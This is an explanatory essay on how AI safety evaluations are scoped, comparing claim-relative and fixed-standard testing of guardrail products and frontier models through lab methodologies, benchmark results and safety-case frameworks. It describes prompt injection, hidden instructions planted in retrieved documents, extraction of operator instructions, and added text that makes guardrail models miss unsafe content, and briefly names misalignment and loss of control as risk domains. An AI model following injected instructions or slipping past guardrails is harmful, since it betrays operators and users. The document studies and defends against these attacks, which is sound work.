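# Should AI safety evaluations be scoped to what developers claim their systems do?

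## What a safety evaluation is measured against

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system, or a protection around one, is safe enough to rely on. Companies consult these evaluations when they buy software, and developers publish the results of their own when they release a new model. The tester can check the developer's public statements about the system, or draw up a list of requirements and apply it to every system of the same kind, whatever its developer has said.

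The choice matters even for a simple product. Suppose a company sells security software for AI chatbots and documents it as blocking prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text that the chatbot's model treats as an instruction from its operator. The documentation does not mention data leakage. A laboratory testing the product must decide whether to test for leakage as well. Buyers will find no leakage result in its report if it leaves the test out, but including the test may mean recording a failure against a vendor that never offered the protection.

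Nobody can infer the missing result from the advertised one, because the two failures have different causes. Prompt injection needs an attacker, and it works because a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, processes its operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents it looks up as a single text. It cannot reliably distinguish which parts carry authority. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) has separate scenarios for direct injection, where the user types the hostile instruction, and indirect injection, where the instruction is in a web page or file that the model reads.

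Leakage can happen without an attacker. Typically, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, users accidentally enter personal details, financial data or credentials into a model, and the system later exposes them in conversation. Leakage and prompt injection can also overlap, since an attacker can use an injected instruction to extract confidential data. SecureIQLab tests that combination as a separate scenario. It also tests whether data from one user's session can appear in another's, which even a perfect injection filter could miss.

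Products of this kind, called guardrails, are software outside an AI model that inspects its inputs, outputs or actions and blocks some of them. (A second laboratory, NSS Labs (2026), calls them "AI Protection Systems".) In the set-up that SecureIQLab describes, the chatbot application first sends a user's question to the guardrail, along with any documents that might help to answer it. The guardrail scans this text for injection attempts and for sensitive data that should not leave the company, and passes what it allows to the model. It then checks the model's answer for leaked personal information, toxic content and malicious code before the user sees it. A vendor can build only some of these checks, which is why one guardrail's documentation may cover injection alone while another's covers a dozen threats.

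The laboratory can choose **claim-relative evaluation**, which means testing a system only on the capabilities or protections that its developer has documented, or **fixed-standard evaluation**, which means testing every system of a kind against the same requirements, whatever its developer claims. A claim is a developer's public statement that a system has a capability, a protection or an acceptable level of risk. A domain is one area of testing, such as prompt injection or data leakage. Leakage is an unclaimed domain for the vendor in the example. An evaluation's scope is the set of domains and conditions it covers.

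A fixed standard needs a list of risks. One widely known list, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), ranks the ten most critical security risks to applications built on large language models. Hundreds of specialists worked on it and drew on thousands of real incidents, so no single vendor could trim it to fit a product. The 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second, according to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*. Excessive agency, the risk that comes from giving an AI system more power to act than its task requires, is third. OWASP wrote the list as guidance for people who build and secure applications, so a tester still has to turn the headings into tests, as SecureIQLab did with the 2025 edition.

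### Frontier models and the documents that come with them

The same choice arises for AI models themselves, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of the category without changing.

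Developers of these models make most of their safety claims in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold, and its promises may cover models that don't exist yet. A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a particular model on its test results, risks and safeguards.

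*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protections. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can meaningfully help a novice with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. If the company then reports that a new model falls short of "High", someone else could check that claim.

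The companies did not all pick the same domains. In the versions that METR compared, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and OpenAI's covered those plus AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's covered five domains, including harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A claim-relative evaluation would take each company's framework as given and check whether the company had done what it promised and whether the conclusions in its system cards were correct. A fixed-standard evaluation would test all the companies' models on the same list of domains, so it would test Meta's for manipulation whether or not Meta's framework covered it.

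### Who decides what

People often describe an evaluation as "independent" or "in-house", as though one word could settle how far to trust it. Designing an evaluation involves at least four decisions, and a different party can make each of them:

- who chooses the domains;
- who chooses the test cases, meaning the individual trials within a domain, such as one particular hostile prompt;
- who sets the pass mark;
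- who runs the test.

Claim-relative and fixed-standard evaluation differ over the choice of domains. Neither term settles the other three decisions.

An independent laboratory may keep its test cases secret and still let the vendor choose the domains. NSS Labs does roughly this. It runs the tests and does not give vendors full access to the test cases in advance, but it aligns the testing with each product's "publicly documented features". Vendors cannot rehearse every attack, but they can determine which kinds their products will face by choosing what to document.

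SecureIQLab writes the list of domains, picks the cases and runs them itself. It advertises this with the line "No vendor designed the criteria". It publishes graded scores without a pass mark and leaves buyers to judge how high a score they need. The list can vary, because SecureIQLab allows opt-in domains, which must be settled before testing starts. It discloses in its final reports where a vendor did not take part.

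European rules for frontier models split the decisions along another line. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice through which developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Every developer that signs must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
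- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior.

The developer must also look for further risks particular to its own model. The code therefore fixes a minimum set of domains, but the developer sets the pass mark. For each of the four risks, the developer defines tiers of model capability and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission requires the tiers to be measurable and at least one to lie above any capability level the model has reached, but it does not dictate where the tiers fall.

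Under the same code, the developer and external evaluators share the work of producing test cases and testing the model. The developer runs its own evaluations, which must be at least state of the art, and normally has qualified external evaluators run some too. It may skip external evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already completed the process, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluators.

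The thresholds for biological weapons that METR quotes show how much the outcome of a safety evaluation depends on the pass mark. OpenAI measured a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compared outcomes with a world without generative AI, and asked whether the model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. All three companies had chosen this domain and might run similar tests, but the same results could put a model over one company's threshold and under another's.

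Developers can also choose who runs the check before the standard is ready. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Their date for control standards is in January. Hiring external auditors does not in itself give them a say in what to measure, so Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria themselves.

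### Whether a claim is true and whether a system is good enough

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization that operates it. A tester who evaluates a system against a standard asks whether what they measured is good enough, which is a different question from whether a claim is true.

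A system can meet a safety standard but fall short of its developer's claims, or the reverse. Suppose a standard requires guardrails to block 90% of a set of injection attacks. One vendor claims that its product blocks 60%, and a laboratory measures 61%, so the claim is true but the product fails the standard. A second vendor claims 99%, and the laboratory measures 94%, so the product meets the standard but the claim is false. A buyer choosing on protection alone would take the second product, while an advertising regulator would act against its vendor.

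A frontier developer may accurately report that it fully followed its own framework, even though the framework omits a risk that an outside standard would include. Another may skip a test it had promised to run and still release a model whose risks are small by any standard.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers may meet the law's reporting duties through their system cards. The passage of the statute that METR reproduces requires developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but it doesn't set any thresholds itself. Under these provisions, a developer could choose a lenient threshold and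 report honestly against it without making a false statement, though misreporting its results against that threshold would break the law.

Certification measures an AI system against a standard and need not consider the developer's own description of the system. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, adopts a definition in which an independent body states that a system has met "some pre-established criteria". NTIA also held that those who put AI systems into the world should prove that the systems perform "as claimed and in a trustworthy manner".

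Claim-relative evaluation can go beyond verification, because a claim can define the domain to be tested without setting a pass mark. For example, a vendor that documents "protection against prompt injection" names a domain but no pass mark. The laboratory must choose its own attacks and scale to evaluate how good the protection is, though only in that domain. If the vendor had advertised a blocking rate against a named set of attacks, the laboratory could simply have checked that rate. Most frontier developers supply both a domain and a pass mark, because the same framework that lists a company's domains also defines its thresholds.

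## Two ways to test AI guardrail products

Two commercial laboratories published plans for testing guardrails in spring 2026. SecureIQLab dated its plan March 4, and NSS Labs released its methodology on April 28. Under both plans, the labs attack the products with hostile prompts and poisoned documents and look at how each product would fit into a company's daily operations. The plans differ on how to treat a product that covers only part of the job.

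### NSS Labs: testing the documented features

NSS Labs divides its tests into eight dimensions. Four cover what a guardrail should stop: prompt injection, theft of confidential data, breaches of the buyer's own policies, and misuse of AI agents (systems that can act through tools such as an email account or a database). The other four cover how the product runs: how it performs under stress, what it records for auditors, how much it slows the application, and whether it works with different AI models. The lab runs hundreds of thousands of attack variations across these dimensions, including disguised wording, false roles and requests for exploit code.

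NSS Labs expects no vendor to support every capability, so it tests only documented features. It plans to report which capabilities each product supports and how the products differ, without naming a winner. It says this is because companies defend themselves in layers. A buyer who pairs one vendor's injection filter with another vendor's data filter needs to know which products complement each other and leave the fewest gaps. A single ranking could mislead that buyer by placing a product that does one job very well below a mediocre product that does many.

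Vendors helped develop the methodology. In a post collected under NSS Labs' *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security*, the laboratory's analyst wrote that the lab had worked with "the major players" in the market to define the tests. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reported that F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, had supported an earlier white paper on the subject. Vendors know their products well and can point out tests that make no technical sense. But consulting them also gives them some influence over the list of dimensions, and each vendor already chooses what to document.

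NSS Labs (2026) described seven dimensions in March, and the April announcement added compatibility with different models as an eighth. NSS Labs' summary of the methodology also has eight areas, but it includes evasion techniques and leaves out model compatibility.

### SecureIQLab: a common list with exceptions

SecureIQLab starts from 24 attack scenarios, which it sorts by where the guardrail has to act:

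- Eight concern input, the text going into the model. Three are forms of direct or indirect prompt injection. The others cover toxic content planted in a database, personal details and payment card numbers that users type in, oversized prompts and floods of requests.
- Thirteen concern output. They include attempts to extract confidential data, leaks between users' sessions, malicious code in the model's answers, toxic content, invented citations, and attempts to obtain the operator's hidden instructions.
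- Three concern retrieval, the step in which an application looks up documents for the model to use. An attacker might hide instructions in a document, plant false information to sway a business decision, or exploit weaknesses in the database itself.

A guardrail that blocked every message would do very well on all 24. SecureIQLab therefore adds eight false-positive scenarios, in which the guardrail should let the text through. One uses security training material that discusses prompt injection. Others use order numbers that look like passwords, 16-digit numbers that are not payment cards, and long contracts that someone wants summarized.

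In the attack scenarios, a product gets 100% for blocking an attack and logging it, 75% for blocking without logging, 25% for logging without blocking, and 0% for doing neither. A guardrail that logged every attack but blocked none would score 25%, the same as one that blocked and logged a quarter of the attacks and missed the rest. A company that needs records for an investigation might value both, but only the second would have prevented any harm.

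SecureIQLab tests each product in the configuration its vendor recommends, with all generally available protections in the relevant domains switched on and no special tuning. It scores ease of deployment, policy management and other operational matters separately from security. It weights the security results by risk and by relevance to companies, but its plan does not include the weights.

This is mostly fixed-standard evaluation, since SecureIQLab didn't base the scenarios on any one product's documentation. The opt-in domains make it partly claim-relative, but the plan does not specify which domains are optional or how a missing one affects the total. SecureIQLab could score a missing domain as zero, leave it out of the average, or print a note beside the score, and this choice can change which of two products ranks higher.

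A common list also goes out of date. SecureIQLab used an OWASP ranking that placed excessive agency sixth. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that it had risen to third. SecureIQLab's plan gives excessive agency one of its 24 scenarios and excludes standalone firewalls for AI agents. A vendor that specializes in controlling agents would have more chance to show its strengths at NSS Labs, where agents are one of the eight dimensions.

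### Leaving the test, and the results so far

A vendor can skip a domain more easily than it can leave SecureIQLab's test. SecureIQLab considers opt-out requests on only three grounds: the product falls outside the scope of the test, it is not yet generally available, or publishing the results would not serve the public interest. SecureIQLab decides whether a ground applies. A vendor that leaves before the configuration phase ends is listed in the results as "Participant, not tested", and one that leaves after testing is listed as "Tested, not published".

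Vendors can apply until the end of the dispute phase, by which time they have seen their preliminary results. A low score is not one of the permitted grounds, but "public interest" is vague enough to give the laboratory considerable discretion. Buyers can at least see from the published label that a result exists. A vendor that declines to volunteer may still be tested, because the timetable allows SecureIQLab to buy the software. The plan lists 18 products under consideration, from companies including Google, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks.

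SecureIQLab funds the comparison itself, but vendors can pay for the right to use their results in marketing. It planned to publish on July 20, 2026, a date also given by AMTSO, the security-testing standards body whose rules it follows, in the listing *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). NSS Labs expected to finish its testing later that year. Searches in early December turned up no comparative results from either program, so for now one can compare only the programs' designs.

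SecureIQLab has also tested guardrails for individual vendors. F5 engaged the laboratory to test its AI Guardrails product, separately from the comparative program, and F5 (2026) reported that the product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 hostile inputs (98.36%) across ten threat categories. The overall figure pools all the inputs, so categories with more inputs count for more. F5's announcement gives rates for five of the ten categories, all above 98.36%, so the combined rate for the other five must be lower.

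A second F5 test shows how products can complement each other. SecureIQLab tested F5's web application firewall, which filters ordinary web traffic, with and without AI Guardrails. According to F5, the firewall's protection against attacks on language models was 19% without the guardrail and 97% with it. This supports NSS Labs' view that buyers should consider layers of protection. It also shows a difficulty for NSS Labs' method, because a laboratory that tested the firewall only against web attacks would not have found the 19% score. Buyers need that score to see that they should add another product.

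The two F5 tests also gave different figures for prompt injection. AI Guardrails blocked 99.33% of injection attacks when tested alone, while the combination blocked 95%. The second test was much smaller, with about 2,000 attacks and harmless inputs, and it covered far more than AI threats. Two tests in the same domain can differ in difficulty.

### Three ways to score the same product

Suppose a laboratory uses SecureIQLab's 24 attack scenarios and weights them equally. Product A claims to protect only input, and scores 90 on it. Product B claims to protect input, output and retrieval, and scores 85 on input, 70 on output and 40 on retrieval. The products and the equal weighting are invented for this example.

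If the laboratory tests only what each vendor claims, A's score is 90. B's is the average over all 24 scenarios:

(8 × 85 + 13 × 70 + 3 × 40) ÷ 24 = 71.25

The laboratory could instead count every unclaimed domain as zero. B's score stays the same because its vendor claimed every domain. A now scores 90 on eight scenarios and zero on the other sixteen, for an average of 30.

Or the laboratory could test A on output and retrieval anyway. Suppose A scores 20 on output, where it happens to catch a few attacks, and 0 on retrieval. Its average over the full list is then 40.8.

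| Scoring rule | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed domains only | 90 | 71.25 |
| Unclaimed domains count as zero | 30 | 71.25 |
| Every domain tested | 40.8 | 71.25 |

The general formulas need one more term. Coverage is the share of a full list of domains, by weight, that an evaluation tested. In a claim-relative evaluation of A it is 8/24, or one third. Write *c* for coverage, *R* for the weighted average score in the claimed domains, and *U* for the weighted average score in the unclaimed ones. Then:

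- score on claimed domains only = *R*
- score with unclaimed domains counted as zero = *c* × *R*
- score with every domain tested = *c* × *R* + (1 − *c*) × *U*

For A, *c* is 1/3, *R* is 90 and *U* is 16.25, the average of thirteen scenarios at 20 and three at 0.

*R* is the right figure for a buyer who wants to know whether a product does its advertised job well, but it is a bad way to compare products that advertise different jobs. A leads B by five points on input, the only job they share, and by almost 19 on *R*. Most of the *R* gap comes from B's harder jobs, and B's vendor could raise its *R* to 75.7 just by withdrawing the claim about retrieval. Someone who already owns a good output filter should compare the input scores instead of the averages.

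A buyer who will install only one product should use the score across every domain tested, because attackers will not limit themselves to the documented ones. B is clearly better for that buyer. A would overtake B only if it averaged about 62 on the sixteen scenarios its vendor never mentioned.

Counting unclaimed domains as zero measures how much of the list a vendor has both promised and delivered. This suits a buyer who wants to hold the vendor to its documentation and would not rely on an undocumented protection that might disappear in the next update. But it understates A's actual protection by almost 11 points, because A does catch something on output. A laboratory that reported 30 without explaining the rule would be reporting failures it had never observed.

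This score helps buyers who combine products, because two products' scores add up if they claim separate domains and neither interferes with the other. Imagine a Product C that claims output only and scores 95 there. With its unclaimed domains counted as zero, C gets 51.5 overall. A and C together get 81.5, well ahead of B, even with no protection for retrieval. NSS Labs wants its reports to help buyers find this sort of pairing, but a league table of single products would hide it, because A and C would both rank below B.

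Publishing coverage beside a claim-relative score would prevent the worst misreadings. If A scores 90 with a coverage of one third, a reader can calculate that its score over the whole list must be between 30, if it fails all the remaining tests, and 96.7, if it passes them all. The range is wide, but it accurately reflects what a buyer knows about A before anyone runs those tests.

All these figures depend on the weights. If the laboratory weighted input, output and retrieval equally, retrieval would count for much more than it does now with its three scenarios. B's score would fall from 71.25 to 65 and A's fully tested score from 40.8 to 36.7, with no change in either product. Readers therefore need the weights as well as the list to work out how a missing domain affected a total.

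The example also doesn't show how each product earned its scores. On SecureIQLab's scale, A could earn its output score of 20 by logging 80% of the attacks and blocking none. A buyer who chose only A would then have no output protection, and A's average of 40.8 would overstate how well it protects them.

### The same problem in research

Researchers who compare guardrail models, which are AI models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, face this problem even when no one is selling a product. Each developer trains its model on its own list of harms, so two models may disagree because one is worse or because they were built to detect different harms.

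Inan and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2023 paper introducing Meta's Llama Guard. Their model had a category for guns and illegal weapons, but Perspective API, a toxicity classifier they compared it with, did not. For an overall comparison, they counted a harmful text as caught if a classifier flagged it under any of its own categories. This gives a classifier credit even if it files a harm under the wrong category, but it doesn't help one that has no related category.

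A comparison can also use a few broad categories, and its result then depends heavily on who picks them. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a product called DKnownAI Guard against guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. They used two categories: threats to an AI agent itself, such as tool abuse, and requests for harmful content, such as hate speech. DKnownAI Guard came first, catching 96.5% of the risky inputs and correctly passing 90.4% of the harmless ones. The researchers work at a company in Beijing that appears to make the winning product. Their result may be accurate for those two categories, but they were chosen without input from competitors whose products were built around other categories.

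Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tried to take the choice of harms away from guardrail developers. They argued that existing benchmarks rely on ad hoc lists of harms that individual organizations thought up. So they collected more than 150 published policies, including regulations, professional rules and online platforms' conduct guidelines, and extracted over 1,000 safety rules in eight domains. For each rule, they had language models write examples that broke it and harmless examples on the same topic. The benchmark, also known as PolyGuard, contains over 100,000 examples.

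They then ran 19 guardrail models on all eight domains, regardless of what each was designed to catch, so this is a fixed-standard evaluation. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The table gives some of their results on a scale of 0 to 100. "Social media" here means messaging platforms, one of three groups that they tested in that domain.

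| Guardrail model | Social media | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 76.8 | 85.9 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| MDJudge 2 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 49.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

LLM Guard had the best score of all 19 guardrails on messaging platforms, Granite Guardian (3B) on finance, and MDJudge 2 on cybersecurity. A developer could truthfully advertise any of the three as the leading guardrail by choosing which domain to report. A single model's scores differ even more across domains. LlamaGuard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity but only 5.3 on rules from the EU's AI Act.

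Azure Content Safety's zero in finance can mislead in the same way as Product A's zeros. A bank choosing a guardrail should take the zero seriously, because the product flagged essentially none of the benchmark's financial violations. But the zero is weak evidence that Microsoft built a bad filter, since there is no particular reason to expect software designed to catch hate speech or violence to recognize insider trading.

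F1 scores need a baseline too. About half of the examples in the benchmark are unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would score about 67, and one that flipped a coin would score about 50. LlamaGuard 3 (1B), the smallest of the LlamaGuard models, scored between 46 and 52 in every domain. That is close to guessing, although the narrow range makes it look like the most consistent guardrail in the study. Kang and colleagues noted that it beat the larger LlamaGuard 3 (8B) on average, but the larger model scored 81.6 on cybersecurity, so it had real ability in at least one domain that can't be seen from its average.

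Results also varied between kinds of harm within a domain. On rules drawn from Instagram's policies, the 19 models averaged 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. A vendor's claim of "social media safety" would cover both, so a laboratory could give the product a good or bad result by choosing which to test. Kang and colleagues also point out that "privacy violation" means something different on social media than in a human resources department.

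The four main versions of LlamaGuard show how the choice of scope can change whether an upgrade looks like an improvement. Across 23 categories from Instagram's policies, the average score rose from 29.4 in the original version to 60.5 in LlamaGuard 4, and the misinformation score rose from 4.5 to 69.2. The hate speech score peaked at 77.7 in LlamaGuard 3 and fell to 73.4 in LlamaGuard 4, so a test of hate speech alone would have shown the latest upgrade making the product worse.

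Most of PolyGuard's policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, and most of its domains are settings such as finance or education. SecureIQLab's scenarios instead follow the path of text through an application. A guardrail could do well on one list and badly on the other without the results contradicting each other.

Matching a test's domains to a developer's claims would still leave the test conditions undecided. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five of the strongest models had all caught, and added text designed to make the models miss them. WildGuard and Granite Guardian (5B) had similar F1 scores in finance on the main benchmark, 86.5 and 85.0. With the added text, WildGuard missed 3.6% of the financial examples it had previously caught, while Granite Guardian (5B) missed 84.2%.

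## The argument for testing only what is claimed

A bank that had seen only the main finance scores of WildGuard and Granite Guardian (5B) could easily have mistaken them for a measure of how well the two models would withstand an attacker. Claim-relative evaluation is partly a response to mistakes of this kind. The best argument for it has five premises:

1. A score is evidence only for a stated claim under stated conditions.
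2. Products have different purposes, so a uniform test penalizes a specialist for failing at work its developer never meant it to do.
3. Where a field has no agreed standard, a fixed one freezes somebody's arbitrary list.
4. A written claim gives buyers and regulators someone to hold responsible.
5. Testing is costly, so testers should concentrate on what users rely on.

The conclusion is that a tester should test only what the developer claims. The premises are mostly sound, but not all of them support letting the developer write the claims.

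### Why a score needs a claim

Under California's earlier rules, companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads reported their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain why ranking the companies by disengagements per mile would be unsound. Each company picked its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so a low rate might mean a better system or easier streets. Crash counts have a similar problem, because a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash. One study of Waymo's cars dealt with this by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers, but its result applies only to the driving conditions it matched.

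Lin and colleagues conclude that an evaluator should start with the claim or decision at stake before choosing the data. They call this "claim-centered evaluation". The evaluator writes down which capability the measurement stands for, how many chances the system had to fail, and under what conditions it ran. The evaluator also records how the data were produced and who had access to them.

A reproducible result may still support the wrong claim, as Zhu and Chang (2026) show in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*. In their simulation, they calibrated a change detector for one level of demand and ran it on 45 batches of data that contained no faults. It raised no alarms in the 15 batches at that level. It raised alarms on 29 batches at two other levels, where the data really had changed, as a change detector should. Counting those alarms as false would give a misleading false-alarm rate of 64%.

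Zhu and Chang also declined to score 17 of 72 combinations of component and demand level, because the system had produced too little data on them. They kept "not evaluated" separate from "evaluated with no signal", a distinction that a laboratory loses if it counts unclaimed domains as zero.

Few researchers would dispute that safety claims must be backed by evidence. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds this theme in about three quarters of the AI ethics and AI safety papers it covers. Developers are less strict in practice. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, analyzed ten benchmarks with public leaderboards, where a developer whose model has the top average score usually calls it the best. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, at least one thing readers would infer from that claim was false. For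 instance, the lead was too small to matter, or it vanished when Oh removed a dataset.

Critics can still object that testers learn useful things nobody had claimed, such as Azure Content Safety's score of zero in finance. This doesn't refute the premise that a score needs a claim, because the zero also supports a claim about how the product performs on that benchmark, though it was framed by the evaluators rather than Microsoft. The developer doesn't have to choose the claim, and Lin and colleagues give that job to the evaluator.

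### Claims that nobody wrote down

Developers and their customers also make claims outside the documentation. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose that institutions prepare a "Validity Case" before they rely on AI to make important decisions about people. This is a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim behind the decision, including claims that people infer from an interface or from how staff use the output. "Claim" here therefore covers more than a developer's public statements.

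Mukundan and colleagues' main example is an employer that wants to reject job applicants automatically, using a model that predicts who will stay for a year. The model did well on people the employer had already hired. Managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Mukundan and colleagues identify three claims here: that the model can forecast how long people stay, that a low score reveals something about character, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. A vendor's documentation might include only the first claim. A tester who checked only that claim could confirm that the model was accurate and never examine the other two, although both affect who gets a job.

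An assessor who reviews a Validity Case can reach four findings, each with its own consequence:

- The claim has no defensible meaning, so the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, so the institution must find more evidence, narrow the use or hold off.
- The evidence supports a limited use, so the institution may rely on the system for that use only.
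- The evidence contradicts the claim, so the institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

In the hiring example, the assessor would have the employer withdraw the claim about character, including from its guidance to managers. The employer could not reject applicants automatically until there was evidence about applicants, because the people already hired are a selected group.

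A guardrail's interface could raise the same issue. Suppose its documentation mentions only prompt injection, but its dashboard shows a green "protected" badge beside every conversation. A laboratory that read only the documentation would test for injection, while one that also counted the badge as a claim would have good reason to test for leakage too. The Validity Case is still a proposal, and Mukundan and colleagues say that someone must check whether different assessors would reach consistent findings.

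### Claims that start from a risk

Engineers in dangerous industries work out which claims they need by building a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 112 studies for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

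Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked one out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagined an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The top claim is that the assistant does not increase the risk above some threshold, such as a number of expected deaths per year. They derive three further claims from it:

- The assistant can add to this risk only by helping novices along one particular route.
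- As long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

The claim about the level of risk needs its own evidence. The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how many harmful requests they get answered and how long this takes. It then estimates how many novices would give up if misuse took that much work. This is good evidence only if the requests resemble those that real misusers would send, the red team is more competent than a typical novice, and the model behaves in the test as it does in deployment. Each of these conditions is also a claim in the safety case.

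Claims derived in this way are hard to leave out. If the developer dropped the claim that there is only one route to harm, the top claim would no longer follow, and a reviewer could see why.

A vendor may instead start from a list of features. If its product filters injections and masks card numbers, the vendor claims both, and a laboratory may find both claims true without anyone having asked what else must be true for customers' data to be safe. If the vendor had started from the requirement that a chatbot must never show one customer's data to another, it would have had to address leaks between sessions, whether or not it had a feature for them.

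The weak point is the choice of the top claim. Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear which hazards a frontier developer should include and who should decide. An earlier framework that Clymer helped write covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so it left out the psychological harm a flattering chatbot might do. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for rubber-stamping a decision. They think current work on frontier AI runs this risk because it focuses on justifying a finished model, whereas safety engineers build the argument from the start of development.

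Developers have begun to apply the idea earlier in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult.

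### Requirements first: the UK principles

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, apply similar reasoning to protections against misuse. They recommend five steps for a developer:

1. State the requirements that the safeguards must satisfy.
2. List the safeguards it plans to use.
3. Gather and document evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
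5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The order matters because the developer commits itself to a goal before it describes its tools. The institute suggests deriving requirements from the developer's safety framework, commitments or usage policies. For example, if a policy forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model, the developer would require its safeguards to prevent such attacks and say which attackers it has in mind. That is much more demanding than a claim to have a cyber filter. But the developer also wrote the policy, and a harm missing from all its documents may never become a requirement. The institute also advises having third parties gather or review the evidence, but this helps with the quality of the tests more than with their scope.

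The institute said it expected to update the principles, but no revised edition appears to have followed. In May 2025 it published *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduced the safety case by Clymer and colleagues and tied test results to a risk threshold. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from October, the institute said it was working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It would struggle to impose any because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

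### Specialist products

A uniform test can be unfair to a specialized product, as it was when the laboratory gave the invented Product A zeros in the domains it didn't claim to cover. It can also make a product look better than it is. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and others in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models did well on their own, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their ordinary resources. Such a model would have scored high on a uniform test of medical knowledge, but a hospital would have learned little from that score about whether patients could use the model safely.

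However, most of the unfairness to specialists comes from averaging results across domains. A laboratory can test a product in every domain, publish the results separately and mark which domains the vendor claimed. Buyers would then see a poor result in an unclaimed domain without mistaking it for a broken promise.

Defenders of claim-relative testing can argue that some results would be meaningless. A filter that reads only text cannot inspect an AI agent's attempt to delete a file if it never receives the command. Giving the filter a zero would be like failing a smoke alarm for not detecting burglars. This justifies writing "not applicable" where a product cannot take a test, but it doesn't justify skipping tests that the product could take and might fail.

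The premise offers little support for limiting tests of frontier models to what developers claim. Lee and colleagues emphasize that developers discover these models' capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. A model may be able to help with a cyberattack even if its developer never intended it to.

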